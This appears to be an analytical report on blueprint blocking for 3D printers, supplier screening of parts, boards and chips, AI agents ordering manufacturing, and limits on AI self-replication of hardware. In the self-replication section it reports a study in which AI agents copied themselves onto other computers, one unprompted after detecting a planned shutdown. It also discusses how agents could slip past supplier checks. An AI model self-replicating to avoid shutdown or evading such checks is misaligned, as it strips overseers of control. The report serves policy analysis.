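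Because of that difference, printers would refuse jobs that are legal where the owner lives if manufacturers used the same software everywhere. Farrar expects in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that they might do so to avoid selling two versions, because New York and California are such large markets. A group of prosecutors has already asked three large manufacturers to install such software on every printer they sell in the United States, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge*.

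Many owners run open-source printer software, which they can change to repair old machines or add features. They could also change it to remove a check for gun parts. Making printers accept files only from the manufacturer's program would make this harder, but it would tie owners to that company. The handshake was meant as a compromise, and ASTM will have to decide whether it is secure enough. Unlike an earlier version, the final California law doesn't make it a crime to disable the technology.

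The coalition also argued that printers lack the computing power to compare shapes, so manufacturers would have to examine every job online. That would expose unpublished inventions, medical devices and anything else people print at home. This privacy risk is avoidable, because the preparation software usually runs on an ordinary computer, which could compare a file with a downloaded list without sending the file anywhere. Regulators could require this, although the list would then need frequent updates and the software would be easier to study.

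Farrar reports a related fear that the list will grow. Once every printer checks its files, a government could add protest items, such as the whistles people printed for demonstrations against immigration raids, and companies could ask it to add spare parts they would rather sell. Neither state plans this. A narrow legal definition of what the list may contain would help. California's definition names only firearms and machine gun conversion devices, which makes it narrower than New York's.

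Courts will have to decide whether blocking restricts free speech. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a 2026 case about New Jersey's ban on distributing gun files, in which a federal appeals court held that computer code is not automatically protected speech. A person has to show that the code expresses something. This reasoning helps the states because blocking software mostly controls what a machine does, but the committee considered the matter unsettled. It was more confident that the California bill was compatible with the right to bear arms, because the Supreme Court has left room for conditions on commercial sales and the bill regulated printers, not guns. The California Rifle and Pistol Association disagrees and calls the bill a de facto ban on ordinary printers.

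### Stopping the casual user

Supporters accept that a determined expert will get past the check, but argue that it only has to stop people who would give up if the printer refused a file they had downloaded. Everytown told the Judiciary Committee that many recent cases involved teenagers too young to buy the guns they were printing. Background checks stop teenagers at gun shops, and a block would add a similar barrier to home printers. Everytown Research's *Printing Violence* presents detection alongside rules for printers in schools and libraries and better moderation of gun files online.

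The best argument for the laws is that a check could deter some people from making gun parts, even if it isn't very accurate against skilled people. Suppose 100 people try to print a gun part, and 70 of them use an unaltered file on an ordinary new printer. If the check stops all 70 and half of those give up, 35 fewer people make the part. The actual benefit depends on how many people use known files and how many give up after a refusal, and nobody has good figures for either. The San Jose teenager had made or nearly made 27 guns, so he had probably learned enough to keep going after one refusal. The check might have had more effect on his first attempt.

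Exact matching would catch casual users, so a state could begin with fingerprints of the most widely shared gun files, checked on the owner's computer. This would raise almost no false alarms and wouldn't expose anyone's designs. It would miss every altered file, and a few people would soon circulate altered ones, so the list would need constant updating. Even so, it would cost little, and if printers kept an anonymous count of refusals, it would show how many people try to print these files.

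Old printers limit the effect of any method. Decker estimates that more than three million 3D printers exist worldwide, and neither law requires their owners to change them. As with DNA synthesizers already in laboratories, it will be years before most machines have the check.

### When an AI makes a new design

Blueprint detection works best when many people share a few designs. Designing a gun part takes skill, so most people who print one use somebody else's file, and a detection library can include the popular ones. An AI system that could produce a new working design for each user would remove this advantage. Exact matching would fail because each file would be new, and shape comparison would catch the part only if it closely resembled one in the library.

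The supporters' case depends heavily on the effort it takes to alter a design, which they expect to stop casual users. A capable AI model could let those users alter a design just by asking. The model's developer might refuse the request and would at least see it in words, whereas the printer receives only a shape with no stated purpose. But this would be a check on the model rather than the printer, and it would cover only models whose developers apply it.

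The design benchmarks showed that current models are not yet reliable at this kind of work. A gun part that fails can injure the person holding the gun, so a cautious user might still prefer a design that others have tested. But benchmark scores have risen quickly, and neither state's ban is likely to start before 2029. If ASTM tests its standard only against today's shared files, the standard could be out of date before any printer has to meet it.

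Detection could also improve. A part that has to fit factory-made components must keep certain dimensions, whoever or whatever designed it, so software could look for the features the part needs to work instead of its overall appearance. DNA screeners want to do something similar with software that predicts what a sequence does. This approach has a similar weakness, because it would also flag holsters, replicas and legal accessories that have to fit the same components.

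Before setting a standard, ASTM or New York's working group could measure how many new gun-part designs each detection program catches and how many harmless objects, such as wall hooks, it refuses. Both numbers are missing from the debate. A trusted laboratory could use AI tools to produce new variants of prohibited parts, keep the files secret, and run them through each program along with a large sample of ordinary print jobs. Microsoft's researchers ran a similar test with redesigned proteins. California's law makes such a test easier by protecting people who share gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology.

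## What do machine shops, circuit board makers and chip foundries check?

Machine shops and circuit board makers mostly check whether they can make a part, whether the customer can pay, and whether trade law lets them deal with that customer. They rarely try to work out what the part is for. Chip foundries have fewer customers and much larger orders. In January 2025, the US government told them to treat some advanced designs as restricted until they had evidence to the contrary.

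### A metal bracket ordered online

Suppose the lamp's designer wants an aluminium bracket for the arm. Xometry takes such orders on its website and passes them to outside workshops. Under its *Terms and Conditions of Sale* for British customers, Xometry checks whether one of these workshops can make the part, and it may get a credit reference. It can reject the order based on either check.

The terms also forbid weapons, parts of weapons and anything else Xometry chooses to prohibit. Xometry will stop production if it learns that an order is for a weapon, but the terms don't describe any inspection to find this out. Xometry gives no assurance that a product is legal, because the design comes from the customer.

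A machinist might recognise the part while making it. But Xometry, which knows the customer, doesn't make the part, and under its *Terms and Conditions* for the European Union, the workshop doesn't learn the customer's name, address or country without a separate agreement. The machinist therefore can't judge whether the part makes sense for that customer.

Some smaller 3D printing services look for weapons more actively. FacFox's *Legal explanation of our policy to prohibit orders of weapon* describes one check before the company confirms an order and another before it ships the parts. If staff find a weapon part at the second check, they destroy it and keep the customer's money. FacFox also bans lookalikes, so its staff don't have to decide whether one would work as a weapon.

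Such checks catch people who openly ask for weapon parts. Print services in Singapore kept receiving regular requests for gun parts after parliament passed a law in 2021 against owning gun blueprints without a licence, according to *OUTLAW3D*. At least one firm noticed fewer requests as the law's start date, 1 July 2025, approached. It is harder to recognise a weapon part when the customer doesn't say what it is. *Our Policy on 3D Printing Firearms*, written by Megan for a British print service, says it is "increasingly difficult" to avoid printing weapon components by accident.

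### Drawings that may not leave the country

Suppliers put most of their compliance work into export law. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most other goods, including those with both civilian and military uses. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the EAR, whether an exporter needs a licence under them depends partly on the destination, the end user, the end use and the exporter's conduct.

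Sending a drawing can count as an export too. Proto Labs' *EMEA Trade Compliance Policy* (2024), which guides the manufacturer's staff in Europe, gives the example of a French customer who uploads a design for an instant quote. Because the company's server is in Britain, the upload is an export before anyone has looked at the file.

In June 2022 the US government suspended the export privileges of three American companies, Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and U.S. Prototype, for 180 days. They had sent technical drawings to China without permission to have prototypes of satellite, rocket and defence parts 3D printed, according to BIS's *Temporary Denial Order Issued for Illegal Export* (2022). The bureau renewed the order a year later (Federal Register, 2023).

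To avoid this, suppliers ask customers to classify their own designs. Xometry asks them to declare any regulated project at the start of the quote and again at checkout. If a customer declares nothing but the drawing carries an export warning, staff pause the job. Xometry's *Drawing discrepancies in ITAR EAR and CUI* explains that staff then ask the customer for an email that gives the part's export classification or states that the project isn't controlled. When in doubt, Xometry treats the part as a military item and sends it only to workshops cleared for such work.

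Fictiv, another manufacturing broker, has automated the first step with software that looks for export-control wording in drawings and can delete the quote and its files when it finds any, according to Fictiv's *How to submit an export controlled project*. The company announced the system in March 2026 (Aerospace Online, 2026). Fictiv refuses ITAR work. Its staff must review other controlled designs, such as navigation systems, before the customer uploads anything. Ordinary commercial parts can go straight through the website.

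Fictiv's software reads the words on a drawing but doesn't determine from the shape whether the part should have carried a warning. Fictiv leaves the classification to the customer. Checking the words protects honest companies from sending a file to the wrong place, but offers little protection against a customer who lies or has never heard of export controls.

Proto Labs asks more of its employees. It screens customers against sanctions lists, trains staff every year and keeps records for at least five years. It also expects staff to watch for warning signs, such as a customer with no website or relevant business background, a product that doesn't suit the customer's business, or a buyer who wants a product without understanding how it performs.

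An AI agent would make several of these signs less reliable. It could answer technical questions fluently for someone who understands nothing about the part, and set up a plausible website. Many of the signs also appear only in conversation, and an instant online order may not involve any conversation.

### What circuit board makers look at

Board makers' terms are much the same. JLCPCB's terms for assembled boards deal with matching components to the parts list and with whether the layout suits its machines. A designer can send a layout from the design program KiCad to production at PCBWay, a competitor, with one click, according to a news item on PCBWay's *BBE2150 application circuit diagram* page. PCBWay's automatic prices for machined parts are still subject to manual review, a student robotics group at the University of Illinois notes on its iRobotics wiki. A person may therefore look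 at the order, although the group mentions only the price.

Hubs, now part of Proto Labs, designs its service for businesses rather than for people buying for personal use. JLCPCB also sells to individuals, and its *US Tariff Policy FAQ* sets out separate delivery terms for them. Requiring every buyer to be a registered company would make customer screening easier, but it would exclude the hobbyists and students who make up part of this market.

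JLCPCB monitors accounts. In October 2025 it closed a small number with a history of "risky IP addresses and risky activities", citing stricter trade compliance requirements. The *Notice of Limited Number of Accounts Access Restrictions* (2025) doesn't define either term. The company finished the orders already in production, which suggests it was worried more about the customers than about particular boards.

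Component sellers also focus on the customer. According to SparkFun's *Export Compliance*, software screens the names and addresses on every order, and staff may ask about the end use. LCSC, a large online parts seller, makes buyers promise that they aren't acting for a sanctioned company and won't use the parts in weapons of mass destruction. PCBONLINE, a board supplier, relies on similar promises in its *Terms of Service*.

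Defence work gets a more careful check. According to NCAB Group's *When is my PCB order covered by ITAR EAR or DFAR* (2024), the circuit board supplier asks for an end-user certificate, which names the final user, along with the request for a price. NCAB also asks whether the product will be exported again. This is close to the question the other suppliers leave out, but NCAB asks it only when it already knows the order is for the military.

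### Suppliers are opening to AI agents

No supplier appears to have published a rule for orders placed by AI agents. The closest is a clause in the *Terms and Conditions* of 3D Services USA, a small printing company, that forbids automated scraping of its quotes. The clause protects the company from nuisance requests and doesn't mention AI.

Several companies already let software place orders. JLCPCB's *JLC API Platform* is an application programming interface (API) that lets a customer's program upload files, get prices, place orders and follow production. It covers boards, stencils and 3D prints. JLCPCB reviews the business and past orders of applicants for the ordering service, and requires them to order regularly. It says it won't have access to any information about its API partners' own customers, so if a partner resells boards, only the partner can screen the person or agent that wants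 them.

Developers have connected this service to language models. Eyalm321's *jlcpcb-mcp* is a free program that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give AI models access to tools. An agent can use it to search for components, upload a board design and place a paid order. The ordering tools are off by default. To use them, the owner has to change a setting and supply credentials that JLCPCB has approved. These are sensible precautions against accidental orders, but once the owner has taken both steps, the agent benefits from the trust the owner has earned through past orders.

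Ordering an assembled board is more awkward. In *oneclick jlc*, the developer npry complains that JLCPCB's API doesn't handle the layout, parts list, chosen components and assembly settings as one package. This is inconvenient for customers, so JLCPCB has a commercial reason to fix it.

The Agent Fabrication Network goes further, since its designers built it for agents from the start. Drio's *Agent Fabrication Network (UFP) MCP server*, a directory entry updated in July 2026, lists tools that let an agent submit a design for printing, machining or sheet metal, compare offers from several makers and create an order. The user then pays through a link, and the network places the order automatically. This payment is a useful human check as long as the agent cannot make payments itself.

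If the maker has a question, the agent relays the user's answer. The maker sees plain text from the network's account, with the user's contact details and links removed. As at Xometry, this makes it harder for the maker to judge the customer. The network could screen customers itself, but the directory entry lists no tool or step for this.

Other companies are preparing for agents in simpler ways. SendCutSend, which cuts sheet metal, publishes an ordering guide, a catalogue of 178 materials and engineering limits for AI agents, and updates them daily. Fractory has a waiting list for its connector. Xometry's developer API is for the workshops that make its parts and doesn't list a way for buyers to order.

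People still review many of these orders. *Autodesk Opens Fusion to AI Agents as SendCutSend Banks $110 Million* (2026) reports that SendCutSend's orders reach the shop floor within seconds, but that staff there and at Xometry check part files after customers order and contact them if a shape can't be made. The article treats this review as the remaining obstacle to full automation, and suggests watching for software that flags impossible parts before customers order. Such software would help honest customers, but it would also give employees fewer chances to notice a dangerous design.

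### Licences for precise machines

Governments also control some of the machines that workshops use. The US Commerce Control List lists the items covered by the EAR, and many of its entries come from lists that countries agree on through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control group (eCFR). The entry for machine tools covers lathes, milling machines and grinders with high precision and several axes of movement.

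A basic milling machine moves its tool in three directions. A five-axis machine can also tilt and turn the tool or the workpiece, so it can cut curved parts such as turbine blades without anyone reclamping them at each angle. Export-control thresholds depend on how many axes can move together and how closely the machine returns to the same position, often to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. Exporters need a licence to ship a controlled machine to many destinations, and officials ask who will use it, where and for what.

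Export licensing relies on applicants describing their equipment accurately. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large machines for milling ship propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied their controls. The paperwork described less capable equipment than the companies sold. American officials later argued that the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines.

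Some manufacturers, including Japan's DMG Mori, now fit their machines with a relocation lock. If a sensor detects that someone has moved the machine, the controller won't run it until the manufacturer confirms the new location and unlocks it. The owner can't approve a move alone, so the lock is stronger than a limit the owner can edit, like the one on the University of Georgia's printer. But the sensor sits in the owner's building for years, where the manufacturer can't see whether anyone tampers with it.

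There is little public evidence on how well these locks work, and manufacturers don't seem to publish how often a lock has stopped an illegal move or failed. Investigators have found many Western and Japanese machine tools in Russian weapons factories since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia bought some of them legally years earlier, and others came through intermediaries, so their presence is better evidence about the whole system of controls than about the locks. A lock can't help if the first buyer lied about the machine's purpose and never moves it.

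Neither the licence nor the lock covers the parts a machine makes once an approved workshop has installed it. A customer who couldn't get a licence to buy a five-axis machine may still be able to order an hour's work on one, and an AI agent would have no reason to want more. Protection then comes from the workshop's own checks on its orders.

### The chip that reached Huawei

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor made by the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. American rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. The chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the authorities. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

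TSMC is one of the world's most sophisticated manufacturers and spends months in technical discussion with each customer. It still made the chips, apparently because the customer's name was acceptable and the restriction depended on who would eventually receive them.

The Commerce Department responded in January 2025 with a rule called *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It put Sophgo on its list of restricted companies the same week. Foundries had previously relied heavily on designers to state whether a chip was powerful enough to need a licence. Under the new rule, a foundry works through these steps:

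1. It asks whether the chip is a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, or with transistors that stand up from the surface instead of lying flat. Older and simpler chips are outside the presumption.
2. If the chip qualifies, the foundry has to presume that it is a restricted AI chip for data centres, and that exporting it needs a licence wherever such chips do.
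3. The presumption falls if an approved or authorised designer states that the chip's performance is below the restricted level. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies. Many others based in Taiwan and allied countries counted as authorised, at first automatically, but from April 2026 only if they had applied for approval.
4. It also falls if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can confirm this if it packages the chip itself outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Otherwise an approved packaging company has to confirm it.

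The rule raises the limit to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for packages without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in most AI processors.

The foundry estimates the count from two numbers, the density of transistors that its process allows and the area of each piece of silicon, or die. With an invented density of 130 million per square millimetre, a die of 100 square millimetres counts as

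130 million × 100 = 13 billion transistors.

Two such dies in one package total 26 billion, which is below the limit, and three total 39 billion, which is above it. The foundry knows both numbers from its own production, so the result doesn't depend on the customer's honesty.

Designers often build a large processor from several small dies. If a foundry counted the transistors on each die separately, a restricted processor could look like a set of ordinary chips. The rule therefore requires someone to count the transistors when the dies are packaged together. This is a practical way to deal with split orders, and it works because very few companies can package advanced chips, whereas anyone can assemble a lamp at home.

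In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would scrap a rule limiting AI chip exports worldwide, which had come out the same week in January as the foundry rule. It left the foundry rule in place. Commerce has kept revising its chip controls, so some of the lists and thresholds above may no longer have applied in late 2026.

### Why the depth of review differs

The costs and numbers of suppliers below are rough, but the differences between the columns are large.

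| | Machined parts and circuit boards | Precise machine tools | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Thousands of workshops, many reached through a few websites | Dozens of manufacturers | About half a dozen foundries |
| Cost of an order | Tens to thousands of dollars | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars | Millions of dollars or more |
| Who the buyer is | Account details, payment and sanctions lists | Licence application | Approved or authorised designer |
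| What the supplier checks in the order | Whether it can make the part, and any export warning | Axes and precision of the machine | Process, transistor count and packaging |
| What stays unchecked | The purpose of most parts | The parts that the machine later makes | The use of chips below the limits |

Cost explains much of this. If an engineer costs $60 an hour, spending half an hour checking what a $50 bracket is for adds $30, or 60% of the price. A month of the same engineer's time costs about $9,600, less than 0.05% of a $20 million chip project. A parts supplier that reviewed every bracket as closely as a foundry reviews a chip would soon lose its customers to one that didn't. It could afford to review a few orders closely, but it would need a good way to choose them.

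### When the buyer is an agent with a valid account

Most of these checks are meant to find a sanctioned company, a forbidden destination or an item on a control list. An agent that orders ordinary parts through its owner's account triggers none of them, even if it is acting without permission or buying one piece of a split order.

The customer's own declaration also becomes less reliable when an AI agent places the order. A supplier that asks online whether a design is export-controlled assumes that a person has read the question and will be held responsible for a false answer. An agent may tick the box because the order can't proceed otherwise, and its owner may never learn about the question. Suppliers could send the declaration to a named person and hold the order until that person replies. Autodesk's *COOLORANGE brings ERP context to manufacturing design* (2026) describes a similar check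 already used in purchasing software, a connector that lets an AI assistant start a purchasing request only with approval.

An owner who intends harm could still give a false answer. For chips, the Commerce Department addressed this problem by choosing a criterion the foundry could measure itself. No single number, like a transistor count, separates restricted machined parts and circuit boards from ordinary ones.

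## What stops AI systems from reproducing their own hardware?

AI systems can't reproduce their own hardware because no set of machines can yet make and assemble all of its own parts, and some of the hardest parts to make are the chips that AI runs on. Copying an AI model onto an existing computer is much easier, and small language models had copied themselves this way by early 2025.

A copied model still needs a computer that somebody has built and a power supply that somebody maintains. Copying can put a model on many of the world's computers, but increasing the number of computers requires new chips, servers and power stations, each of which takes far longer to make than a copy of a file.

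### Copying a model onto another computer

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai. Each was a language model with software that let it run commands on a computer. The researchers asked each system to copy itself onto another machine it could access, without telling it how. To succeed, the system had to transfer the model and this software, install whatever was missing, and start a copy that could answer questions and keep running without the original.

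Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves. A model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in one attempt out of ten, and a model with 123 billion succeeded in seven. In another scenario, the researchers saw a system copy itself without an explicit instruction after it found signs that people planned to shut it down.

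The systems didn't have to pay for a computer or break into one, which would be among the harder parts of escaping human control. The researchers also mainly used models whose files anyone can download. An agent that runs on a company's private model can copy its own control software, but the copy stops working when the company cuts off access, unless the agent has also stolen the model.

By February 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could do only a few of the tasks involved in replication. The models in the Fudan test ranked well below those companies' best models, and current models are much more capable. A good agent can probably now copy a downloadable model onto an available machine fairly easily.

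### From von Neumann's machine to a printer that prints printers

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. Sceptics argued that it would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) explains how von Neumann's design avoids this problem. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back any that the instructions don't require, and joins the rest into a second machine. It then copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine first follows it as instructions and then duplicates it.

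Von Neumann also worked on a mathematical version, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. Each square changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He proved that a pattern on this grid could build a copy of itself. The proof removed the logical objection but did not cover where a real machine would get its parts.

Almost any machine can "replicate" if its parts are complicated enough. A NASA team imagined a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a real robot from 2003 that was not far from this, assembling a copy of itself in 135 seconds from a small set of ready-made sections. A claim that robots are building robots therefore means little until we know how complete the parts are when they reach the factory.

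In a ten-week study in the summer of 1980, a NASA team tried to design a lunar factory that received nothing except sunlight and lunar soil. A spacecraft would land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, where some robots would melt the soil into a floor and others would dig. The factory would extract metals, make parts, assemble them into more machines, and spread a roof of solar cells over the growing site. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the same design and assume that the seed could make its own mass in machinery each year. If every machine helped to build the next one, the factory could produce about 4 billion tons a year after 18 years, roughly the industrial output of the whole world at the time. They called their figures for the seed's components crude estimates, and nobody has built the factory.

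RepRap, a much more modest project, succeeded. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath invented a cheap 3D printer that could print many of its own plastic parts. People bought the other parts and assembled the machine. According to Jones and colleagues, there were about 4,500 of these printers after two and a half years.

The project chose technology that would make its printer easier to copy. A milling machine needs a heavy base to withstand the force of cutting, but a printer that lays down soft plastic can have a light frame. The designers rejected any process that needed a laser, because a printer was unlikely ever to make one. They also required any part the printer couldn't make to be cheap and sold worldwide.

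Estimates differ on how much of itself a RepRap 3D printer makes. Printed plastic made up 48% of the components in two early models, while the figure on RepRap's own website is 70%. According to the site, later versions will make their own circuitry, but not their chips.

### Why the last few percent matter

A system with complete closure makes every part it needs, so it can grow for as long as it has energy and raw materials. If a system makes only some of its parts, it has partial closure and can grow only as fast as somebody supplies the rest. Engineers who study self-replication call the supplied parts "vitamins", because the system needs them in small amounts and can't make them.

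Suppose a factory makes 100 kg robots, and each one contains 2 kg of imported parts. If 2,000 kg of those parts arrive each year, the factory can finish

2,000 / 2 = 1,000 robots a year.

Building ten more factories wouldn't change this. In general, the limit is the weight of imports divided by the imported weight per robot:

| Closure by weight | Imported parts per robot | Most robots per year |
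|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 kg | 200 |
| 98% | 2 kg | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 kg | 2,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 kg | 20,000 |
| 100% | none | No limit from imports |

Going from 98% to 99% doubles the output. The limit on imported parts also eventually makes growth linear instead of exponential. If the factory makes 100 robots in its first year and doubles its output every year, it will make 800 in the fourth. In the fifth year it would make 1,600, but it has only enough imported parts for 1,000. From then on it makes 1,000 robots a year.

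The weight of the parts a factory can't make is a poor guide to how hard they are to make. A robot's chips may weigh only a few grams, so a factory could make 99.9% of the robot by weight and still be unable to produce one that moves. Freitas and Zachary report that earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90 to 96% of what was needed could be made on site. The rest might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

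Adding a machine to make a missing part can create new gaps, since the new machine has parts of its own. Imagine a factory with 1,000 kinds of part. If each kind requires, on average, another half a kind that the factory doesn't already make, the list grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and settles at

1,000 / (1 − 0.5) = 2,000 kinds.

With an average of 0.9, it settles at 10,000, but with an average of 1 or more it never settles and the factory can't achieve closure. Freitas and Zachary argue that the average for real industry must be below 1, because the world's machines make all the world's machines. They also say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

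Materials have the same problem. NASA's team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get enough of each element:

soil per kilogram of factory = share of the element in the factory / (share in the soil × share recovered).

Lunar soil is about 13.2% iron and 0.00144% copper, and the team assumed that the factory could recover 93% of each. If half of the factory's weight is iron, supplying the iron for each kilogram of factory takes about 4 kg of soil. If a thousandth of its weight is copper, supplying the copper takes about 75 kg.

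The team found that a factory could get more than 90% of its materials from 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram. Getting all of them would take 45 kg for the team's own design, which used 18 elements, and almost 3,000 kg for a factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% would probably be cheaper. Designers can also raise closure by choosing simpler machines, as the RepRap project did, but nobody yet knows how to make a competitive AI chip from simple parts.

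### Chips and the machines that print them

Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand process steps and up to 500 chemicals, and each step has to be extremely reliable. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, only about 37% of the chips would survive. A robot workforce would therefore have to learn the steps and also match the precision that foundries have reached over decades of measuring and correcting their processes.

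The most advanced chips also depend on lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the circuit patterns. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it relies on specialist suppliers for the mirrors and lasers. So even a country with its own foundries can't easily copy the equipment inside them. The US foundry rule on advanced chips works partly because so few companies can make them, and an AI system trying to build its own chips would depend on the same companies.

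Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control over such bottlenecks may give states and companies power that doesn't come from military strength. AI's help with chip design doesn't remove these bottlenecks.

### Bearings, copper, power and people

Some ordinary parts are also hard to make. The balls in a good bearing must be round to within a fraction of a micrometre, and the machines that grind them need precise bearings too. Robots use many bearings, along with motors that contain copper wire and usually strong magnets. These parts have far more suppliers than advanced chips do, so they are more likely to slow a growing robot industry than to stop it.

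Raw materials are a smaller obstacle than people often expect. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, examines them. Copper is among the more difficult metals to obtain. The ores miners use have fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today, so they have to dig and crush more rock to get the same amount of metal. Aluminium can replace copper in many uses. It conducts 61% as well for the same thickness and weighs a third as much, and motors wound with it are only about 1.3 times larger. Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Oil is scarcer, and Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large by today's methods would use up most of the reserves.

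Energy is a tighter limit. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* compares industries by payback time, the time an industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything its suppliers use. With current technology, energy production has the longest payback time of any essential industry. An economy can't keep growing faster than its slowest essential industry can replace itself. For example, if power stations had a payback time of two years, growth couldn't exceed 50% a year for long.

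Even where electricity is plentiful, the grid may not be able to deliver it to a new site. Marciniak describes how data centres helped use up grid capacity in parts of West London, where some housing developers were told from 2022 onwards that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Power lines often take longer to build than power stations because they need land and permits along the whole route. An AI system that could build a generator beside its own data centre would avoid some of this delay, but it would still need land and permits for the generator.

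Skilled workers are scarce too. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona plant because it couldn't find enough people experienced in installing the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. TSMC had the money, designs and machines, so the delay came from local workers lacking knowledge that its staff had. An AI model could learn some of this from records, but much of it may exist only in people's habits and in fixes nobody wrote down.

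Building a factory takes time even when all the materials and equipment are available. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but Binder says most factories take one to two years. Robot crews working day and night might finish one in three to six months. Chip plants are harder to speed up because they need cleanrooms and long periods of testing.

### What robot factories automate

Factories where robots build robots have existed for more than 40 years, but they have automated only part of the work. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC planned to open near Lake Yamanaka in November 1980. It would make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff. In five years FANUC hoped to produce $300 million worth with 200 people, less than a tenth of the number an ordinary factory would need.

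*Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that robots at Agile Robots' Munich factory assemble other robots, while people do the trickiest work, such as making the hands and doing final assembly. Agile Robots, a German company that makes robot arms and a humanoid robot, aims to ship thousands of units this year and credits its speed partly to Chinese suppliers.

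Both examples are about assembly. They show that a robot factory can employ very few people, which is useful for estimating costs, but they provide almost no evidence about closure, because the chips, motors and raw metal come from elsewhere. The factory would soon stop without those deliveries. The jobs that people still do in Munich are consistent with robot tests in which general AI models did badly at tasks requiring precise contact.

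### Three stages of faster industry

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI removed these limits one at a time. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, and it describes the article as a rough research note. It expects industrial growth to speed up in three stages:

| Stage | What changes | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI plans the work and advises each worker | Physical output rises about tenfold, once |
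| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots do all physical work, including making robots | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines build a wide range of things | Doubling takes days or weeks |

AI-directed labour needs no new robots. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them as they work. Forethought gets its tenfold figure by assuming that workers become twice as productive, that firms become three times better organised, and that the number of manual workers doubles as people who lose office jobs take up physical ones. Multiplying those gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. It bases the estimate for firms on a comparison of today's best firms with the average, and assumes that AI could bring nearly all firms up to the level of the best.

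Forethought estimates the speed of the robot stage in two ways. The first compares output with capital. American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 (the article prints both figures as billions). At that rate, the capital would take about two years to produce value equal to its own. AI management and round-the-clock work might cut this to a year or less. The second estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years to account for the cost of new factories, then shortens it again because AI would reduce labour costs.

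These estimates are guesses about a world in which robots can do any manual job, and Forethought's conclusion varies between "about one year" and "a few years". By comparison, the last doubling of the number of robots worldwide took six years. The estimate for nanotechnology is weaker still because it relies on how fast fruit flies and rats reproduce. This shows that complex things can multiply quickly, but not that engineers could build a machine that does so.

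### How Binder estimates a doubling time

Binder reached a similar figure using a more careful method. He started from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A made-up economy with only one industry shows how the calculation works.

Suppose the industry makes machines, and they are also the only thing it uses. Half of each year's output gets used up as inputs. The other half can become new equipment. Making one unit a year requires half a unit of equipment. If nobody consumes anything and equipment never wears out, then

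growth rate = share of output left over / equipment needed per unit of yearly output = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, or 100% a year.

The new equipment starts working as soon as it is ready, so growth compounds all the time, like interest that a bank adds every moment. The doubling time is therefore

ln 2 / 1 ≈ 0.69 years,

or a little over eight months. If people consumed half of what was left over, growth would fall to 50% a year and the doubling time would rise to about 1.4 years.

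Binder does this for 398 industries at once. Steel, for instance, has to cover the steel that every industry uses up, the steel in worn-out equipment that needs replacing, and the steel in new equipment. Writing *x* for the list of outputs, *A* for inputs used up, *D* for replacement, *K* for equipment needed and *g* for the growth rate,

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

A computer calculates the mix of industries that gives the highest steady growth rate, *g*. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how to find this maximum. The resulting economy produces much more machinery and metal than today's, and far fewer consumer goods and services.

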